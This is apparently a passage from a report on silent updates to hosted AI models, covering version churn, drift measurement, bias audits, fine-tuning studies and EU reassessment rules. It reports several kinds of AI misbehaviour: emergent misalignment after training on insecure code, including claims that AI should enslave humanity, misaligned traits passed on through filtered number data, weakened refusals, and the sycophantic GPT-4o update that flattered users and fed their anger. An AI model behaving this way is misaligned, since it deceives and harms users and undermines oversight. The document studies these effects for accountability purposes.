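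As the last row shows, software that requested deepseek-chat throughout those nineteen months received ten successive versions without the customer choosing a new model. One of them, which addressed complaints about mixed Chinese and English, lasted a week before DeepSeek replaced it with a version it labelled experimental. The longest interval between versions was 150 days. DeepSeek announced all ten, so an attentive customer could have kept track. It discontinued the deepseek-chat name in July 2026.

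These intervals are far shorter than the five years or so that led up to the new Levothyrox. Patients typically took Eprex for 11 months before they became anaemic. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about five flagship models in that time.

### How long old versions last

Customers do not have to move to each new model immediately, but version life, the time from a version's release to its replacement or withdrawal, limits how long they can wait. The Claude models that Anthropic released in 2025 and has since retired lasted 12 to 14 months. GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026.

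Some versions are replaced much sooner. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October, 56 days later, it was sending requests for that model to 3.8 Flash. It plans to do the same after 63 days with Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced in October as its most capable model.

Notice periods vary too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised ones, but can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It warns that previews may get as little as two weeks. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google announced the change to Gemini 4 Argon two weeks ahead. On 18 September it told users of Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model was not deprecated, but on 2 November it deprecated the model, with effect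 from 1 December.

Services differ in how they handle requests for retired models. When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail, and the customer has to choose a replacement. On the Gemini API, Google has been sending such requests to another model. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to 3.8 Flash, although Google warns that differences between the two can break customers' software. On Google's cloud-computing service, requests for a retired model typically fail, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. Failed requests are inconvenient, but they alert the customer to the change. If the software keeps working on a different model, the customer may not examine it until someone notices a problem.

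A date in a model's name does not always prevent such a switch. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the older name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to it, even though "03-25" suggested a fixed version from 25 March. A name without a date can also refer to a fixed snapshot, as Anthropic's newer names do. Before adopting these names, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release and recommended dated versions for products in use.

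### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can also look for changes that no changelog mentions. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some APIs reveal these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to monitor 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. They requested a single token from each endpoint every hour for more than four months and looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities. They estimated the cost at 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

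The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints across seven of the ten providers. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, told them they could not share details, though Nebius AI said it made changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not guarantee that a host will keep running it the same way. The study provides less evidence about closed models because only some APIs reveal the probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not provide them.

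*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a newer method that needs only the model's answers. It costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. Outsiders can therefore monitor models cheaply, but they can detect only that something has changed, not whether new weights, lower precision or a software upgrade shifted the model's output.

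Some providers have also removed settings that make comparisons easier, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers vary less, so a real change is easier to detect. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic dropped it from the version of its API dated October 2026.

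### The Silent Updates scorecard

A more basic problem is that people outside a company may be unable to match the system in use to the one in the company's safety report. Abraham and Bucknall examined this for nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

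The researchers wrote 29 questions and fixed the scoring rules before they began. The questions covered version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement policy, links between safety tests and released versions, repeatability, and support for outside monitoring. One researcher then scored each company using its public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. Each score had to be supported by a quoted passage with its source and date, and the researchers collected more than 270 entries. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified the scores. When no company earned a point on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

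The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere came slightly ahead of OpenAI in percentage terms because the questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
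| A public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can hold on to | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
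| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Providers document launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. Only two of the nine providers flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated model snapshot the chatbot uses. Six hosts scored three on a separate four-question test, and Fireworks AI scored two. Most hosts lost a point for not disclosing details such as numerical precision.

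Abraham and Bucknall describe the missing link as a break in the "chain of custody", a term from criminal investigations for the record of who has held a piece of evidence. They checked whether each provider's latest safety document identified the exact version tested, whether that version was still available, and whether the methods were clear enough for someone else to repeat the tests. They found that no provider met all three conditions.

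OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 did not identify which snapshot had produced its scores, so an auditor could not test the same one. The forty-page report gave detailed scores for systems it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers requested snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

Anthropic came closest to fully linking its evaluations to the model customers use. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. But some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures do not describe the product customers use.

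Anthropic still received no credit for letting outsiders confirm the match, because the model name in an API response is only the company's own statement. Outsiders cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are those in the report. This is a demanding standard. A customer who trusts Anthropic can already link the Opus 4.7 weights to their evaluation, which a GPT-5 customer could not do.

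A batch number is only the maker's statement too, and a counterfeiter can print a false one. People can rely on it because inspectors visit factories and anyone can buy the tablets and analyse them, as the French medicines agency did with Levothyrox. A customer of a hosted model doesn't have the weights to analyse. Inspection could still work for AI if an independent body had access to the provider's systems, even if the public had no technical way to verify the provider's statements.

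Outsiders may also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere forbids it explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses against building competing products. Those clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking but may never stop an academic auditor. In July 2025, however, Anthropic cut off its competitor OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

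Only one person assigned the study's scores. The co-author checked the evidence but did not score it independently, so small differences between companies mean little. The paper is also inconsistent about how many providers document behaviour changes by version, giving both three and four. Meta was harder to assess because its API had a waiting list for part of the study. The main limit is that the researchers used only public evidence. A company may keep excellent internal records and still score badly, and a low score does not show that it serves anything other than what it tested. The firmest result is that there is no public means of confirmation, since the researchers looked for a counterexample and a single one would have overturned it.

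### Systems that stay the same

Providers can keep much of an AI system unchanged if they choose to. Anthropic keeps the weights of each named model fixed. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from the deployment's files. Changing even one character in a file changes the hash. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and request the same deployment later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample. Hosts can also publish the numerical precision of their models, as Together AI does.

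Someone who downloads open weights can have even more control. They can calculate the hash themselves, keep the system prompt and tools unchanged, and run the whole system on their own computer for as long as the hardware lasts. A system run this way is closer to a fixed drug than anything a hosted service offers.

Continual change is therefore largely a choice by providers, and by customers who use aliases, but they often have good reasons for it. Customers want the image bug fixed. Filters need updating when people find new ways around them. Old models also take up computing capacity, which Anthropic gives as its reason for retiring them. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying, and it has committed to preserving the weights. Providers could disclose all of these changes and still make them, and they could keep old snapshots available to auditors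 after ordinary customers have moved on.

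## How far behaviour and capability move after a change

The rules for changing an approved drug are based on the assumption that a small change in the recipe usually makes a small difference to the patient, though phenytoin and Eprex were exceptions. Regulators could treat updates to AI systems similarly if small changes usually made small differences to what the systems do. Researchers have measured several kinds of change, and the effects range from nothing detectable to a complete reversal of behaviour.

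### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in how a system behaves under the same name. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging language models in use, propose a simple measure:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

Here x is a request of the kind the system normally receives, and g_t(x) and g_t+1(x) are the outcomes that version t and the next version give for it. D is the probability that these outcomes differ. Outcomes are broad categories, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. A company estimates D by running both versions on a fixed set of test requests.

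Suppose the firm with the coding assistant keeps 1,000 old bug reports for this purpose. It sorts responses by whether the assistant proposes a fix, asks for more information or declines. When the provider releases a new snapshot, the firm sends every report to both versions. The category differs for 130 reports, so D is 13%.

Some of those differences would have appeared by chance, even without an update. The firm therefore runs each version a second time. The old version's two runs differ on 40 reports and the new version's on 60, an average of 5%. Subtracting this from 13% leaves 8% as drift beyond chance. With 1,000 reports, that figure is uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

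The 8% left after the subtraction is the average over all reports of ½ Σ(p_k − q_k)², where p_k and q_k are the probabilities that the old and new versions give outcome k. It is therefore not quite a count of reports whose outcome has changed. It is zero only when both versions have the same probabilities, so the subtraction makes sense, but squaring shrinks moderate shifts. If the old version declined a request one time in ten and the new version declines it three times in ten, the request contributes only 0.04, although refusals have tripled.

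In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, one of the models then behind ChatGPT. Between the two versions, 27% of its opinions changed. Chance explains only a small part of this change. The March version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% of questions and the June version to 7.0%, and subtracting the average of these two rates leaves about 22%.

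D has several limitations. Abbas and colleagues point out that a change may be an improvement, so a high D only identifies requests that someone should inspect. They add that D misses a change in content if the category stays the same, so a bug fix that now leaves a security hole still counts as a fix. D also gives every request equal weight, whether the result is a clumsy comment or a deleted database. It covers only the requests in the test set. The firm's bug reports would not include a web page with planted instructions, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests would probably not turn up among 1,000.

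Average scores can hide even more change. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point between March and June, while 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but the June versions also corrected old mistakes and made new ones, so a hospital that had worked out which questions to double-check would have had to do so again.

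### The same name a few months later

In the best-known test from the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues gave each model 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step and decide whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Most of GPT-4's apparent loss of mathematical skill between March and June occurred because it stopped following an instruction to write out its working. In March, when asked whether numbers were prime or composite, it followed the instruction and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it answered in about four characters and called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were composite, so it scored about 50%. Without the instruction, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June.

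The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March. The June version was therefore better at programming, but it would still have broken any software that ran its output directly.

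Other changes were probably deliberate. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and it became harder to trick into answering them. Some measures hardly moved. Scores on visual puzzles, for example, rose by about two points for both models. Chen and colleagues also cite ChatLog, a project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were below 5%. The amount of drift researchers find therefore depends heavily on which tests they use.

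These models are old, but similar reversals have happened since. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. Graders recorded good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. The subject was sensitive for OpenAI, which had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

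In mid-August 2025, the model behind the name gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on the benchmark. In the researchers' own results from early October, on the same benchmark, the ratio had roughly reversed. The name is an alias, so the most likely explanation is that it pointed to a new snapshot by then.

The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, and GPT-5 itself did the grading, so the exact ratios mean little. But an older alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, behaved about the same on both dates, so a difference in method is unlikely to have produced the reversal. Although the change was an improvement, anyone who still relied on the August results in October would have been badly wrong about the product.

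### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran a much larger test over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each call gave a model a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then asked whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, only the founder changed. Facchini combined 36 names, each suggesting a gender and one of six origins, with six universities to make 216 founders. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less famous ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model assessed each founder 25 times per pitch.

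All four models tested in September 2025 favoured founders from elite universities. Facchini does not claim this is unfair, since investors might have sound reasons for the same preference. The preference suited the study because it was large and appeared in every model, so a change would be easy to detect.

A year later, only one of the four models was still available under its old name through the same service. Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash. Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411 with three months' notice, although it had promised six in its policy. Together AI had removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini had used, though the model's weights are public.

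The surviving model was OpenAI's dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as before. On average, it offered elite founders €16,950 more than the others in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Measured in standard deviations, which allow for how widely the amounts vary, the premium fell by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37. Other biases also changed, including a premium of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over white American ones, which disappeared.

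The strength of this finding depends on what counts as an independent observation. If every call counts, the fall in the elite premium is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.029, after correcting for testing nine effects). If only the 36 names count, which is the better test for a claim about founders in general, the fall could easily be chance (p = 0.585). But when Facchini tested all nine effects together, again counting by name, the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). The elite premium was also stable in a retest of the same model five weeks later, rising only from 0.37 to 0.38, about a tenth the size of the change over the year.

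The cause is unknown. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but it has not given a date for any such change to GPT-4.1. The 2025 responses also contain no record of which model produced them, so Facchini had to identify it from the saved code.

The successors of the four models also favoured elite founders, sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones €30,435 more. Its 2026 model funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement, although the bias had mostly moved to the decision about whom to fund.

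Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", which depends on whether a property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls when the model changes. The preference for elite universities appears to belong to the whole class. It was present in all 16 runs of the original pitch, and in 33 of 36 combinations when six models each assessed six pitches. Facchini suggests that the models learned it from similar records of past investments. Such a bias persists when a provider replaces a model. But evidence about its size covers only one model on one date, and no longer applies once the provider changes that model, perhaps without the customer noticing. Auditors could test whole classes of models, or providers could keep versions fixed and identify the version in every response.

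The theory fits the results, but Facchini developed it after seeing the first two rounds, so those rounds don't test it independently. All the data also come from one kind of decision. "Expires" is a strong word for what happened to GPT-4.1, because an auditor who reported in 2025 that the model clearly favoured elite founders would still have been right in 2026. The audit would have misled people only if the exact figure mattered, as it would with a legal limit between 0.37 and 0.47. This could be a problem in New York City, where a bias audit of hiring software is valid for up to a year.

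Over five weeks, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's V4 model and Mistral's newer model showed no change that remained statistically significant after correction. Claude Fable 5.1's premium clearly rose, from 0.71 to 0.88, while the model's name stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had varied almost as much within a single run, so the model was probably just erratic. Google had already replaced the sixth model, so it could not be compared.

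### Fine-tuning

Researchers who fine-tune a model know exactly what they changed and can compare the result with the original, unlike outsiders watching a hosted model.

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found the same effect in two newer open-weight models after fine-tuning them on correct answers to medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, fell by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. The test had only 35 requests, and Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, so the sizes are rough. Still, a company could weaken a model's safeguards while training it on accurate data to be a better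 medical assistant.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on flawed code presented as educational. The same code could therefore have very different effects depending on how the training examples framed it.

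How often the hostile answers appeared depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% rate is a better guide to how common the behaviour was.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned two copies of each, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun". Another AI model scored the answers, and the difference between the two copies'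 scores measured the effect of the insecure code apart from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, three did in one run, and seven did in neither. The two that did in both runs each had more than 200 billion weights. Misalignment also tended to appear late in training. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task but still behaved about as well as the copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

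A developer that saves and tests intermediate versions can therefore avoid much of this risk. Customers who fine-tune a closed model may not have that option. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they slowed its training instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice seems to cause misalignment on other subjects more readily than fine-tuning it on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that had been deliberately misaligned by fine-tuning on narrow medical, financial and sports material. The models gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of 168 prompts about other subjects. Betley and colleagues used different models and questions, so their rates cannot be compared directly with these, but a customer would notice rates this high.

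Such models also go wrong in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier findings that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly. It distinguishes both from a loss of refusals, in which a model obeys harmful requests but does not volunteer harm. A test for one of these problems can miss the others. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, so nobody can yet predict from the training data alone which problem to test for.

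### Changes that leave the weights alone

Kaplan's experiments also show how much a single setting can matter. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, replacing some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan then asked the copies questions about self-interest, such as whether they would turn down access or resources they did not need for their task. The table gives the fall in acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

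| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

Each row describes one set of weights. At 75%, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. It would have passed a test with reasoning on, then failed badly for a customer who switched reasoning off to save money. Kaplan put every question to each model twice to measure chance variation. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, so a gap of 1.2 points is probably noise and a gap of 30 is not.

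A little reasoning hid most of the problem. In a separate run, the fall at 75% was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences). The reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers that followed, so it did not conceal bad intentions. The gap may arise because fine-tuning on plain questions and answers mostly changed how the model behaves when it answers immediately. Both models in the study are small, and Kaplan damaged them deliberately, so the gap may be narrower in an ordinary product. However, OpenAI's default reasoning effort has changed between releases, so customers could see this kind of shift in behaviour without changing the setting themselves.

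Behaviour also depends on the interface. OpenAI describes its chat aliases in the API as matching the models in ChatGPT, but Kirgis and colleagues found large differences when they ran the same conversations through both. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and suggested outside help about one fortieth as often. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. The researchers could not determine which part of the system layer was responsible, or confirm that the weights were identical.

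Scaffolds mainly affect what a system can do. In the 2023 comparison, Chen and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a scaffold that searched Wikipedia to answer complicated questions. GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer to 1.2% of them in March and 37.8% in June. One reason for the low March score was that the scaffold required replies in a particular format. In one case, the March version found the answer but wrote it in the wrong format, and the scaffold returned an error. The March score therefore partly reflected a poor fit between the model and the scaffold, which a developer might have fixed without new training.

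In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues estimated the size of such gains for a range of techniques, including tools, better prompts and scaffolds. Some of these also needed a little fine-tuning. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

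The gains can still be large for the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score. Because 100% is the highest possible score, the test cannot measure how much further the adapted setup might have taken the model.

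The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies because it gives each model the same help, but it is a poor guide to the most a model can do. If a regulator set a limit of 80% on a test of some dangerous skill and used only a standard setup, a model with a similar gap would pass, then exceed the limit once somebody wrote better software around it.

### Which changes can count as minor

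The FDA's Level 1 changes are small shifts in a tablet's ingredients, which a company can measure by weight. AI developers have no comparable measure. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from well behaved to violent within 32 steps of training on the same data, and a few extra characters broke GPT-4's code.

Measuring changes inside the model does not solve this either, because a regulator relying on that measure alone could worry more about harmless training than harmful training. Kaplan used published software to track patterns in the models' internal activity that other researchers had linked to seeking power. The shift in this measure from training Qwen on correct medical advice was about twice the additional shift from harmful advice, but the correct advice did not make the model's answers more self-interested.

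Training data that looks harmless can still change a model significantly. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a reviewer who read all of that data would have found only numbers.

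These experiments probably exaggerate the danger of a typical update. In most of them, researchers set out to cause harm, whereas providers try to avoid it and test for it. But refusals also fell after training on correct medical advice, and the formatting and reasoning effects occurred without any bad data. It is therefore unsafe to presume that even a small, well-meant change to the weights is minor.

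There is a better case for letting providers move an unchanged model to another server first and report it later, as drug makers do with minor changes, provided they also run a quick comparison. Kaplan's readings for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and half of Facchini's six models showed no reliable change over five weeks. The shift in Claude Fable 5.1 is a reason to run the comparison anyway. Compression deserves more caution because it alters the weights. Abbas and colleagues warn that a tiny average loss of accuracy may fall mostly on rare cases where mistakes are serious.

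Changes to a prompt are harder to classify because a change that is minor for safety can still inconvenience users. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, presented as the unmodified Qwen's own answers. With reasoning on, the model's answers about self-interest moved by less than 1 point, but it failed to finish 55 of 790 test questions, compared with none when the earlier exchanges were correct.

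Whether a change is minor can also depend on the customer's task. When Chishti and colleagues compared several Claude models on 25 programming prompts, database and login functions stayed stable, but output in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data, often changed. Some models returned an empty result, and one wrapped the data in an extra layer. The test was small and manual, but its results fit the earlier experience with GPT-4's code. A provider could fairly call such an update minor for people who read the answers, but a customer whose billing software processes them would need to test it first.

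A new tool should never count as a minor change by default. After gaining a web browser, the coding assistant could give the same outcome on all 1,000 of the firm's old bug reports (D = 0), but the firm would still have to write new tests for what the browser lets the assistant do.

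## Testing each change before it is released

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI had tested the new version before release, and most of the results had looked good.

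### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company changes a model that is already in use. Staff devise many small adjustments to the training, test them separately, then combine them in one new version and test that. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. The rating combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

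The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings probably made this worse, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

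| Check before release | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as intended | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | Did not block the release |
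| A/B test | A small share of users get the new version, and staff compare ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its published guidelines for its models discourage it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The numbers were favourable but a few testers were uneasy, and OpenAI released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

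The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. Agreeing on endpoints with a regulator in advance, as drug developers do, makes this kind of mistake less likely, but it would have helped here only if the regulator had thought to ask about flattery. Otherwise, the regulator might well have approved OpenAI's update based on the same results.

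OpenAI's staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and could see the problem by Sunday. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. As with Levothyrox, going back was possible because the old version still existed.

OpenAI then said it would treat deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when nobody could measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

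These changes were sensible, but they rely on OpenAI's own judgment, and outsiders cannot see how often a tester's unease now stops a release. They also did not solve the problem at once. The poor results that Kirgis and colleagues recorded for gpt-5-chat-latest date from mid-August, more than three months later.

### When European rules require new tests

The European Union has the most detailed rules on when a company must reassess a changed model. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A provider can meet these duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Signing is optional, but the Commission offers signatories less paperwork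 and more legal certainty.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that deals with dangerous capabilities. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

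Signatories carry out two levels of testing. The lighter level can consist of automated tests, which a company runs at trigger points that it chooses and justifies itself. These might be a date, an amount of training, a wider group of users or a new tool. The heavier level is a full assessment, in which the company identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It sets out the results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

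| Situation | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches one of the company's own trigger points | Lighter tests | At that point |
| The company is about to put a model on the market | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release |
| The company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case that the risks are acceptable | New full assessment and updated report | Before releasing the change |
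| Something else undermines that case, such as a serious incident or a better test method | New full assessment and updated report | Within a reasonable time |
| The model is still among the company's most capable | New full assessment and updated report | At least every six months |

Measure 7.6, the rule on changes, lists examples of changes that can matter, including "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Post-training covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and inference compute is the amount of computing allowed for each answer. The measure therefore covers much of the system layer as well as the weights. It would cover the coding assistant's web browser if the provider of a covered model added the browser and this materially changed one of the systemic risks.

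In that case, the provider could no longer add the browser overnight. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations in a full assessment. The provider would not have to repeat work that was still valid, so it could concentrate on what the model could do with internet access. If the small firm connected the browser itself, using its own scaffold, it would have no duties under this part of the code. The provider would have to respond only if it learned that customers were using its model in a materially different way.

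A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI has recently released a new flagship model about every 67 days, so few of its models would remain the most capable for six months. The six-monthly rule matters more for a company that rarely releases major models but keeps adjusting the ones it has.

Another exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, and the company must have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The newer model must not create a materially different way for harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible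 or harmless gains. The company must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

For such a model, the company can skip the independent outside evaluation, the six-monthly updates and the public summary of its report. A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model could qualify, as could one with a minor bug fixed. Most flagship models would not qualify, because companies release them to improve on the previous model's scores.

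The benchmarks are better at detecting new abilities than harmful behaviour, such as the hostile responses that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause. The exemption's last condition covers such behaviour only if the company knows about it or has reason to suspect it. A company that relies on the exemption would therefore be wise to compare the two models' behaviour as well as their benchmark scores.

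### Assessment without approval

Even after a full assessment, the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office does not have to agree before the release. The office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers could then be using a changed model for three weeks before the regulator sees all the evidence. The AI Act does allow the Commission to restrict or recall a model afterwards and to fine its provider. However, these rules do not meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, because they require testing but give the regulator no veto before release.

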